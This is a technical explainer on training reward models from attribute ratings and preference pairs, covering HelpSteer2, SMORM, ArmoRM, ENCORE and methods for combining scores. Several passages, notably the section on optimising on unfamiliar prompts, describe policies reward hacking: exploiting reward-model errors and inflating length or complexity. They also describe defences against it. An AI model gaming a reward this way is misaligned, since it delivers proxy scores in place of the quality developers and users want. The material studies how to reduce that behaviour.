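Reward models trained on the new dataset were much better. The usual test at the time was *RewardBench* (2024), a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better response higher, so guessing gives 50%. Llama 3 70B scored 66.1% after training on HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, even though HelpSteer2 has little more than half as many rated responses. Higher agreement among raters probably helped, but the prompts and the models that wrote the responses had changed too.

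### Ratings by a language model

UltraFeedback, another dataset from 2023, uses GPT-4 to score responses on qualities such as truthfulness and instruction following. These ratings are cheap enough that the dataset has about 240,000 rated responses, 11 times as many as HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer team distrusted such labels because nobody had established GPT-4's biases as an annotator and few projects had people check its ratings. They also pointed out that OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models.

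Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained the same networks on HelpSteer2, which has human ratings, and UltraFeedback, which has AI ratings. With Gemma 2B, HelpSteer2 gave the better reward model, at 55.8% on RewardBench compared with 50.6% for UltraFeedback. They cite this as a reason to doubt AI ratings. But with Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback gave the better model, at 76.3% compared with 66.0% for HelpSteer2. The larger network may have made better use of UltraFeedback, the larger dataset, though two networks are too few to tell.

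### The regression loss and its fixed scale

To learn from ratings, developers replace the single output of a scalar reward model with one output per attribute and train each output to match its rating. For a response with ratings $s_1, \dots, s_5$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \big(w_k^\top h(x,y) - s_k\big)^2,$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the network's internal state at the last token and $w_k$ holds the weights for attribute $k$. The five outputs share everything except these final weights.

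Suppose annotators gave the friendly Everest answer 3 for helpfulness, 2 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. A model that predicts 3.5, 2.5, 4, 1 and 2 has a loss of 0.5. Adding 5 to every prediction raises this loss to 135.5, but would leave a Bradley-Terry loss unchanged.

Adding a shift $f(x)$ that varies from prompt to prompt now also increases the loss. If the predictions for a prompt are right on average, the shift adds $f(x)^2$ to their mean squared error, so the best choice is $f(x) = 0$. This makes scores comparable across prompts, so a developer can discard every response below a fixed helpfulness score.

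The less annotators agree on what a 3 means, the less reliable the scale is. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. The team found that this made the scores better calibrated, but it also made each rating partly a comparison. Holding people and language models to the same standard is even harder. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used both as annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and chose pairwise labels because they considered a common rating standard impractical.

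### Five attributes or one impression?

The definitions of correctness and helpfulness overlap, because for most questions a response with all the pertinent facts and no errors is helpful. In HelpSteer2, the two ratings have a correlation of 0.943, so either one accounts for 89% of the variance in the other.

The first HelpSteer dataset shows the same redundancy. Wang and colleagues report that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. But correctness alone explains 72.7% (its correlation with helpfulness is 0.8525), so the other three attributes add 0.3 percentage points. Each contribution is statistically significant, but with 37,000 responses even tiny effects can be.

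HelpSteer2 gives a reasonable explanation for the high correlation in its data. The responses came from stronger models and were nearly all coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4, so factual errors became the main reason responses were unhelpful. The other possibility is a halo effect, in which an annotator forms one impression of a response and bases both ratings on it.

A rough calculation suggests that some of this happened. Each final score is an average over three annotators, and if individual annotators agree at 0.79, that average has a reliability of about 0.92 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Two averaged scores with unrelated errors could then correlate at 0.92 at most, even if correctness and helpfulness were the same quality. The actual correlation is slightly higher, so an annotator's error in one rating probably carried over into the other. This is weak evidence,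 because the calculation treats kappa as a correlation and ignores the effects of filtering. A proper test would have different people rate the two attributes.

Verbosity and complexity are clearly separate from helpfulness, so rating them adds information, but annotators agree on them much less, which makes the ratings noisy. The attributes that annotators rate consistently are close to duplicates of each other. NVIDIA gave no weight to complexity or verbosity when it combined the predicted scores into one reward for training.

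Those two attributes might still help indirectly. The HelpSteer2 team argue that training a network to predict verbosity can teach it to distinguish length from quality. RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses, has a hard category in which the better response is concise and the worse one is detailed. When Zhang's team compared nine reward models on this category, Nemotron-4 340B, which NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2, came first with 56.1%, and the best scalar model scored 53.0%. But Nemotron is at least 17 times the size of the scalar models, and ArmoRM, an attribute-based model with 8 billion parameters, came fifth with 50.1%. Nemotron also had the lowest score of the nine in the easy category, where the better response is the detailed one, so its results could reflect a weaker preference for detail in general as well as better judgment.

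### What filtering out disagreement costs

Agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2, measured by kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 before the final filter. Part of the increase came from clearer guidelines, for example on how to rate a response to an unclear request. The annotation company also removed people who consistently disagreed with others. When five people had rated a response, the team kept only the three ratings closest to each other, which raises kappa even if nobody's judgment improves.

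Suppose three annotators rate the friendly Everest answer for helpfulness. One notices the false claim about pasta and gives it a 1, and the other two give it a 4. The gap exceeds 2 points, so two more annotators rate the answer. One of them also spots the error and gives it a 1, and the other gives it a 4. The three closest ratings are the 4s, so the answer enters the dataset with a high score and perfect agreement, and the ratings from the two annotators who noticed the error are discarded. The average of all five ratings would have been 2.8.

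The final filter then removed prompts where the remaining ratings for either response still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the data. The team acknowledges that such differences can reflect people's preferences as well as misunderstandings. Removing these prompts leaves fewer examples of questions that divide people, and the average of the remaining ratings doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed. Methods that use disagreement as a signal would need the discarded ratings.

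There is a strong practical argument for filtering, though. RewardBench's Chat-Hard category tests fine distinctions between decent responses, where noisy labels do the most harm. Llama 3 70B scored 59.7% there after training on HelpSteer and 80.3% after training on HelpSteer2. Such benchmarks have one right answer per item, so they favor models trained on a clean consensus and don't measure what a reward model loses by learning nothing about minorities.

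### Regression and Bradley-Terry on the same responses

NVIDIA's team credited some of HelpSteer2's success to the ratings, which give a network more information than a binary choice does, but they had not yet compared the two kinds of label on the same responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison using preferences collected alongside the original ratings. After rating both responses, annotators had chosen the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, with no option to declare a tie. The team removed pairs on which the choices were widely scattered or averaged out to about zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

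Two variants of the Bradley-Terry loss use the strength of preference, $m = 1$, 2 or 3. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The margin loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$, pushes the model toward a larger gap when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$, has the same effect as including each preference $m$ times in the data.

| Training of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | RewardBench |
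|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

(Extrapolation means moving the network's weights further along the line from the regression model to the final one.)

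The best regression model and the best model trained only with Bradley-Terry are effectively tied. With 2,985 test items, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so most gaps in the table are small compared with the noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format matters less than using everything the annotators recorded, including the strength of their preferences.

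Comparing the first two rows shows that adding four attributes to helpfulness did not improve results and may have slightly hurt them. This would be expected if correctness nearly duplicates helpfulness and the other three attributes are noisy. However, RewardBench only tests whether a model picks the better response overall, so it does not measure whether the model can explain its choice.

Ratings and preferences complemented each other. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so direct comparisons capture differences that a five-point scale misses. Ratings, in turn, show whether both responses are good or both are poor. But the second stage of training does not keep rewards on the fixed scale. The final model started from a regression on scores between 0 and 4, and its rewards on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

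### SMORM: both losses on one network

Training in two stages is one way to combine the labels. Zhang's team trained on both at once with SMORM, the Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model, and Zhang and colleagues published the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. One network $f$ turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features. A scalar head with weights $w_S$ and an attribute head with weights $W_M$ both read those features. The loss adds the two familiar ones:

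$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top[f(x,y_c) - f(x,y_r)]\big) + \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert W_M^\top f(x,y) - s\big\rVert^2.$$

The first average is over preference pairs and the second is over rated responses, and the two datasets may have no texts in common. After training, a developer can use the scalar head alone (SMORM-F), the mean of the attribute scores (SMORM-L), or the average of the two (SMORM-M). Each option needs only one pass through the network.

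Zhang and colleagues trained SMORM and separate single-head models, then compared their RewardBench scores.

| Network and training data | Scalar model alone | SMORM-F | Attribute model alone | SMORM-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
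| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Joint training improved both heads every time. Some of the improvement is due to more data, because SMORM was trained on both datasets and each single-head model on only one. A smaller experiment with Llama 3.2 3B avoids this problem by deriving the preference pairs from the ratings. The attribute score still rose from 50.0% to 56.3% on UltraFeedback and from 51.3% to 56.8% on HelpSteer2. This suggests that the second loss itself helps, although the models did only slightly better than guessing.

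The team also advertises a 7-billion-parameter SMORM as outperforming NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model, which was trained on the same ratings. SMORM scored 89.0% and NVIDIA's model 88.8%, but SMORM was also trained on 40,000 preference pairs.

### Optimising on unfamiliar prompts

A reward model that scores better on a test set may still fail when a policy is trained against it. To check for this, Zhang's team trained Gemma 2B reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork project and on HelpSteer2 ratings. They kept only the rated responses that also appeared in the pairs, so the ratings gave the attribute head new labels but no new texts. They used prompts from another collection, Unified-Feedback, for PPO and for best-of-n with up to 405 samples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Unified-Feedback preferences served as the gold reward model. They ran PPO without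 a KL penalty, which left the policy free to exploit any errors in the reward model it was trained against.

Two existing defences against reward hacking gave mixed results. With GRM, which also trains the reward model to keep generating text, the gold score rose under PPO, but under best-of-n it fell as selection became stronger. With ODIN, which learns separate rewards for quality and length, the gold score rose modestly under best-of-n but declined under PPO. With SMORM, the gold score rose in both settings and ended higher than with any of the alternatives.

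Zhang and colleagues also trained a scalar model and an attribute model separately and averaged their scores. This combination did better than GRM and ODIN, but under best-of-n it did worse than the scalar model alone. They attribute this to the weakness of the attribute model, which is plausible given their other results, where Gemma 2B trained only on HelpSteer2 ratings was right on just 55.8% of RewardBench items. For example, if the scalar model scores the correct response 0.5 higher and an unreliable attribute model scores the wrong one 0.8 higher, the average favors the wrong response.

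Another weakness of averaging is that each model's influence depends on how widely its scores spread, because attribute scores lie roughly between 0 and 4 while a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed range. SMORM-M has the same weakness, which may partly explain why SMORM-F did about as well. SMORM-F is also simpler to use because it outputs one number, like any scalar reward model, and uses the attribute ratings only during training.

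SMORM was less necessary with a stronger network. With reward models based on Mistral 7B, neither the ordinary scalar model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, though SMORM still achieved higher gold scores. In a separate test, GPT-4o judged policies trained on 20,000 examples from Unified-Feedback itself. The policy trained with SMORM-F won 75.7% of comparisons against the policy trained on an ordinary scalar reward and lost 23.8%.

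To find out what the ordinary scalar reward model had encouraged, the team scored the policies' responses on all five attributes. Training against that model increased only complexity and verbosity, and the other three declined. Training against SMORM-F increased all five. This fits the idea that preference labels teach a model to favour long, elaborate answers. But the scores came from SMORM's own attribute head, which shares its features with the reward that the SMORM-F policy was trained to maximise, so an independent judge would have been more convincing.

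### What the SMORM theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the scalar head alone does so well. Let $r_s$ be its score and $r_m$ the mean attribute score. The theorem says that for every response

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\,r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon,$$

so a high scalar score guarantees a minimum attribute score. The constant $c$ is a ratio of two averages over the preference pairs: how far the attribute head places the chosen response above the rejected one, divided by how far the scalar head does.

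The theorem assumes that the features are bounded and vary in every direction in both datasets, and that the attribute head does not score rejected responses higher than chosen ones on average. It also assumes that each head has reached its optimum. The proof replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error, which gives both heads an exact solution. It then splits the attribute weights into a part that points in the same direction as the scalar weights and a remainder. The first part contributes $c\,r_s$. Because the features are bounded, the remainder can lower the score by no more than some $\varepsilon$.

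The guarantee is weak when $\varepsilon$ is large. With $c = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, responses with scalar scores of 4 and 2 are guaranteed attribute scores of at least −0.2 and −0.6. The second response may still have the higher attribute score, because these are only lower bounds. If the attribute head scores chosen and rejected responses equally on average, $c$ is zero and the scalar score gives no guarantee about the attribute score.

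The theorem also doesn't explain why joint training helps. With the features fixed, the attribute head's solution depends only on the rated responses and would be the same without a scalar head, so any benefit must come from better features.

A second theorem treats the ratings and choices as two noisy measurements that depend on the same network parameters. Adding a second kind of measurement increases the information about those parameters and reduces the error of both heads as the amount of data grows. The theorem assumes that one set of parameters can fit both kinds of label. Real labels may need different features, as the team's tests hint. When the team weighted the attribute loss ten times as heavily as the scalar loss, SMORM-F did slightly worse than an ordinary scalar model. When they weighted it a hundredth as heavily, the attribute head did slightly worse than one trained alone.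 Both heads benefited from joint training at the weights in between.

RM-Bench pairs written in the same style provide more direct evidence that joint training improves the features. The two responses in such a pair should get similar complexity scores, but an attribute model trained alone scored them quite differently, and the difference had a variance of 1.29. Joint training reduced this variance to 0.11, while the variance for helpfulness fell only from 0.83 to 0.62. Noise in the style attributes therefore had much less influence on the total score.

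### Benchmark standings from 2024 to 2026

Models trained on attribute ratings led RewardBench for part of 2024. In June, Nemotron-4 340B was first with 92.0%, and ArmoRM scored 90.8% with far fewer parameters. In October, the model that combined helpfulness regression with Bradley-Terry training scored 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 entries.

By then, researchers had doubts about what the RewardBench leaderboard measured. GPT-4 had supplied some of its labels. The October model was within 2.2 points of a leading Skywork model on the Chat-Hard subsets with human labels, but 11 to 19 points behind on those labelled by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspected that the Skywork model benefited from GPT-4 judgments in its training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after policy training. Liu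 and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found no consistent gain on seven newer measures as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. It uses mostly unpublished prompts from real users, and in most categories the reward model must pick the one correct response among four, so guessing gives 25%. Scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the original. Researchers were still using the new version in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested language model judges on it.

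A scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led the paper's table as it stood in April 2026. It scored 84.1%, ahead of a 72-billion-parameter language model judge with 82.1%. The table doesn't include language models released in 2026. The Skywork model learned from 26 million preference pairs using only the Bradley-Terry loss. Liu's team also compared smaller models from the same series with older models, including two trained on attribute ratings.

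| Reward model | Main training signal | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Mean of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | Attribute ratings | 90.4 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | Helpfulness ratings, then preferences | 93.9 | 76.7 | 71.6 |
| Skywork V2, 0.6B | 26 million pairs | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork V2, 1.7B | 26 million pairs | 90.3 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| Skywork V2, 8B (Qwen3) | 26 million pairs | 93.7 | 78.2 | 79.3 |

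The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model has a higher average score across seven benchmarks than a 70-billion-parameter model trained on some of the most carefully collected human ratings. For ranking responses by overall quality, training on a very large set of well-chosen pairs has so far worked better than training on attribute scores.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attributes, because the models also differ in their base networks, age and amount of data. Results from SMORM suggest that ratings help less when preference data are plentiful. SMORM-F's advantage over a scalar model fell from 6.8 to 4.6 points with Gemma and from 9.3 to 3.5 with Mistral when the number of preference pairs rose from 40,000 to 400,000, although the source of the ratings also changed. It isn't known whether any advantage would remain at 26 million pairs.

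A high rank is also an unreliable guide to choosing a reward model for training. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate well with best-of-n results, but that PPO can perform very poorly if the reward model and the policy come from different model families. For PPO, a lower-ranked reward model from the policy's own family may be a better choice.

Skywork's method still made some use of attributes. Before labelling a pair in the first stage of data collection, Liu's team had a language model list the qualities a user would want in that particular response and write guidelines for judging it. Human annotators corrected these notes for the pairs they checked, and used them to decide which response was better. Each of the 26 million labels still records a single preference, but for part of the data, that preference was based on criteria written for the individual prompt.

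## Combining attribute scores into one reward

Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO all use a single number per response, so a developer with several attribute scores must combine them into one, a step called scalarisation. How the developer combines them determines how much a gain in one quality can offset a loss in another. Annotators make that decision themselves when they choose between whole responses.

### Weighted sums

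The simplest rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Suppose three answers to the same question have the following scores for correctness and completeness, each rated from 0 to 4. The last three columns show the reward when correctness has a weight of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 and completeness has the remaining weight.

| Answer | Correctness | Completeness | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
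| A | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| C | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The ranking of A and B reverses at equal weights, but C never has the highest reward. If correctness has weight $w$, A's reward is $2+2w$ and B's is $4-2w$. These two rewards always average 3, so at least one is 3 or more, above C's 2.9.

Yet C is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other answer is at least as good on every attribute and better on one. A is less complete than C, and B is less correct. A user who wants a fairly correct and fairly complete answer might well choose C, but no choice of weights will rank it first. On a plot of correctness against completeness, C lies just below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum can only select answers on the outer edge. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026)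 notes that weighted sums recover the whole Pareto front (the set of Pareto-optimal options) when the front is convex.

Losing C matters less if only average scores count. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 3 on both attributes, which beats C. But each user sees one answer, which either leaves a lot out or gets a lot wrong.

Policy training with a KL penalty also softens the effect. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the three answers start out equally likely and the attributes have equal weights, C's final probability is 31% at $\beta = 1$ and 16% at $\beta = 0.1$. Best-of-n, by contrast, never returns C if A or B is also in the sample.

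### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights work poorly when prompts vary, because safety should count heavily for a question about dangerous chemicals and hardly at all for an algebra problem. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a network to set the weights for each prompt. The resulting reward model, ArmoRM, appeared in the benchmark comparisons above.

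They started with a scalar reward model based on Llama 3 8B, froze it, and used regression to train 19 linear outputs that predict attribute ratings from its internal state. The ratings came from eight datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and were all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They kept attributes with similar names separate because different judges had rated them under different guidelines. Each response had ratings only from its own dataset, so they left the missing ones out of the loss.

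The team then added a gating network, a small neural network that reads the frozen model's internal state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets and kept everything else fixed. Nobody has to specify the weights, because the gating network learns how to set them from people's choices.

Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, and a sum with no negative weights would inherit that bias. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple $\lambda_i$ of the verbosity score $r_{\text{verb}}$ from each attribute score $r_i$. They chose $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. With $g_i(x)$ for the gating weights, the reward is

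$$R = \sum_i g_i(x)\,(r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verb}}) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i \;-\; \Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\,\lambda_i\Big)\, r_{\text{verb}}.$$

The second form shows that the correction is a single penalty on verbosity, whose size depends on the prompt. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 for correctness. A detailed answer that scores 0.8 on correctness and 0.6 on verbosity has its correctness score reduced to 0.5, while a brief answer that scores 0.7 and 0.2 is reduced only to 0.6 and now ranks higher. The correction removes the correlation on UltraFeedback, but it may return on other data, including text that a policy generates after training.

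ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the scalar model it was built on. Both figures include some older test sets at half weight, so ArmoRM's is lower than the 90.8 given earlier. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on Chat-Hard and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. The paper doesn't compare the gating network with fixed weights, so the gain could also come from the ratings, the verbosity correction or the additional preference data. That data included 80,000 pairs based on Lightman's step-by-step mathematics labels, which may have helped with reasoning.

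### What ArmoRM's weights explain

ArmoRM's reward is a weighted sum of attribute scores, so a developer can calculate exactly how much each attribute contributes to the gap between two responses. The gating network reads only the prompt, so both responses get the same weights. Leaving out the verbosity correction, suppose the weights are 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for completeness. If response A scores 2 points higher than response B on correctness and 2 points lower on completeness, correctness contributes +1.4 and completeness −0.6, so A's reward is 0.8 higher. A developer who finds that an unwanted quality contributes too much can reduce its weight.

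This breakdown doesn't explain the attribute scores themselves. If the friendly Everest answer gets a high correctness score, the weights don't show whether the false pasta sentence lowered it. A developer can also see which weights the gating network produced for a prompt, but not why.

Overlapping attributes make the weights harder to interpret. ArmoRM scores both correctness and helpfulness, which nearly coincide in HelpSteer's ratings, along with UltraFeedback's versions of helpfulness and truthfulness. Moving weight between such similar attributes would barely change the ranking, so preference data are weak evidence of which ones people cared about.

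People's ratings contain more than a general impression. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the priorities people stated with how they rated AI models. The models' average ratings on seven attributes were strongly correlated, which suggests a common factor of perceived quality. Even with that factor removed, people who gave an attribute high priority tended to favour models that other participants considered strong on it. The coefficient for this relationship was 0.85 when the attributes were measured by other participants' ratings, but 0.00 when they were measured by proxies computed from the text. A large weight on "correctness" is therefore informative only if the score measures what people mean by the word.

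*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) split ArmoRM's reward into contributions from 64 network components, such as attention layers. It then swapped each component's activity between a better and a worse response and measured the change in reward. A component's contribution did not predict the effect of swapping it, with an average rank correlation of −0.03. The test used only three pairs of responses and examined parts of the network instead of attributes, but it illustrates why an exact breakdown of a score can be a poor guide to its causes.

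### ENCORE: less weight for rules with scattered ratings

Learning the weights requires preference data, and choosing them by grid search on a benchmark risks overfitting to that benchmark. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) sets fixed weights using only the distribution of the ratings.

Their reward model scores responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes based on race, gender or sexual orientation. Llama 3 70B supplied the training ratings, from 0 to 1, for both responses in about 70,000 preference pairs. The team calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings,

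$$H_k = -\sum_s p_k(s)\log p_k(s),$$

where $p_k(s)$ is the share of responses to which rule $k$ gives the rating $s$. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over all possible values.

Rules with higher entropy were less accurate at picking the response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one preference dataset and −0.96 on another. The extended version, *ENCORE* (2025), found similar correlations with a smaller rating model (−0.94) and with 20 rules (−0.89).

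ENCORE gives rule $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 2$ by default. A rule with an entropy of 0.5 gets 2.1 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2. Lower values of $\tau$ concentrate the weight on the lowest-entropy rules, and higher values make the weights more equal. The default adjustment is fairly mild. If the judge uses eleven ratings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, entropy cannot exceed $\log 11 = 2.4$, so no rule can have more than 3.3 times the weight of another.

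Li and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench's safety tasks, starting from two existing reward models.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model with the same starting weights | 82.7 | 79.3 |
| One rule, chosen at random | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Random weights | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Equal weights | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Gating network, as in ArmoRM | 86.0 | – |
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 83.1 |

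ENCORE came first both times, but its lead over equal weights with Llama 3.1 came mostly from one of the five tasks, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Accuracy on the other four tasks changed by no more than about 2 points. With Llama 3, equal weights did worse than random ones, so they were a weak baseline there. The gating network beat equal weights by only half a point, perhaps because the prompts all concern safety and so don't need very different weights.

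### When entropy should predict accuracy

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that a rule with evenly spread ratings behaves like random guessing. They also prove that if weights start near zero and are learned with the Bradley-Terry loss, the weight of a "maximally entropic" rule stays near zero. But in the theorem, such a rule is one that does not rate better responses higher, which is different from having evenly spread ratings. Suppose a rule rates ten responses 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, from worst to best. Its ratings are spread as evenly as possible, yet it ranks every pair correctly.

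A rule that scores every response 1 has zero entropy, so it gets the largest weight even though it cannot distinguish between any two responses. The extended version of *ENCORE* describes constant ratings as unlikely from a capable judge. Constant ratings would also leave the ranking unchanged, because they add the same amount to every response's reward.

High entropy should therefore indicate unreliable ratings when the spread comes mainly from an unsure judge, but be misleading when the responses really do differ. Safety rules plausibly fit the first case. Most responses clearly comply with a rule against stereotyping, for example, so widely scattered ratings suggest that the judge is unsure how to apply it.

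General attributes may not meet this condition. HelpSteer2's coherence ratings are nearly all high, so they probably have low entropy, but they track helpfulness much less closely than the correctness ratings do. ENCORE could well therefore give coherence more weight than correctness. A developer with even a small set of human preferences can avoid this mistake by checking each attribute's accuracy against them.

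### Minimums and thresholds

A weighted sum lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another, whatever the weights are. Using the lowest score as the reward prevents this. A and B then get 2 and C gets 2.9, so C wins. But the minimum ignores every score except the lowest, so an answer with a correctness of 2.9 and a completeness of 4 would only tie with C. The attributes also need comparable scales, so that a 2.9 for correctness is as good as a 2.9 for completeness.

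Another option is to set a threshold on one attribute and rank the remaining answers by the other. If correctness must be at least 2.5, B is excluded and C ranks above A on completeness. A threshold of 3 leaves only A, while at a threshold of 2, B qualifies and ranks first. Thresholds are especially awkward with Bradley-Terry rewards because these are not comparable across prompts.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

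Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, get around this problem by measuring each reward against a reference for the same prompt. They transform the reward for attribute $i$ into

$$u_i(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

and add the transformed rewards. Subtracting the reference reward $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ removes the prompt's constant.

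The formula follows from a definition of the goal. A response counts as good on an attribute if a judge would prefer it to the reference response, which has probability $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ under the Bradley-Terry model. The team want a policy that favours responses in proportion to their probability of being good. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies a response's original probability by $e^u$, so $u$ has to be the logarithm of the probability of being good. If the judgments on different attributes are independent for a given prompt and response, their probabilities multiply, so the logarithms add up to the log-probability that the response is good on every attribute.

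The team compare two responses. One beats the reference 90% of the time on both attributes, and the other beats it 45% of the time on the first attribute and 99% on the second. Their raw rewards have the same total, so adding the rewards scores them equally. However, the probability of being good on both attributes is 81% for the balanced response and 45% for the lopsided one.

Far below the reference, $u_i$ rises almost one for one with the reward, and above the reference it levels off, so the policy gains more by improving weak responses than by improving strong ones. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Training multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by about 10 with raw rewards, but by only 1.01 with transformed rewards. A person would hardly notice the difference between these responses, and the reward model may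 be wrong about it.

The balance between attributes now depends on the reference rewards. If the scores of A, B and C were Bradley-Terry rewards and the reference scored 3 on both attributes, C would have a 23% chance of being good on both, compared with 20% for A and for B. But if the reference scored 8, all three answers would fall where the curve is nearly straight, and A and B would again rank above C. Raising the reference for one attribute also works like raising its weight, so the developer still has to choose the trade-off.

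For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and used the estimated 85th percentile of the responses' rewards. They lowered the references when combining the two attributes, using medians for best-of-n.

They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both attributes. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums, under both best-of-n and PPO. This held even when the policy stayed close to the starting model and had little room for reward hacking, which suggests that balancing the two attributes better helped in itself. The advantage grew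 as KL divergence from the starting model increased and the weighted sum's results got worse.

In experiments with a single attribute, the transformation also made the policy less likely to format answers as lists or advise the user to see a professional, two habits that reward models tend to score highly. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made results worse.

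The two-attribute test somewhat favours the new method, because it counts a response as a win only if it does well on both attributes, which is what the transformed sum is designed to encourage. The evaluating model was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share their errors.

The independence assumption is a bigger problem when attributes overlap. If two attributes are the same quality under different names, and a response has a 50% chance of being good on that quality, its chance of being good on both is also 50%. The formula gives 25%, in effect counting the quality twice. Correctness and helpfulness are close to this case in HelpSteer2's human ratings.

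### Letting judges call two responses incomparable

These rules all start from a separate score for each attribute. Drago and colleagues ask whether several objectives can be recovered from comparisons of whole options if the judge may decline to choose. Their judge can prefer either option, call the two equivalent, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect, an answer that ordinary preference datasets rarely keep.

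The team's multi-objective Bradley-Terry model assumes that each option has a hidden score on each of $d$ objectives. Let $\delta$ be the list of differences between the two options. Each possible answer gets a value:

$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \beta + \gamma\sqrt{d}\;\mathrm{std}(\delta).$$

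The probability of an answer is $e^h$ for that answer divided by the sum of $e^h$ over all four. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the judge calls options equivalent or incomparable (this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty), and $\gamma$ sets the sensitivity to conflict. The standard deviation is large when the options differ by unequal amounts on different objectives. With one objective and without the answers "equal" and "incomparable", the model reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry.

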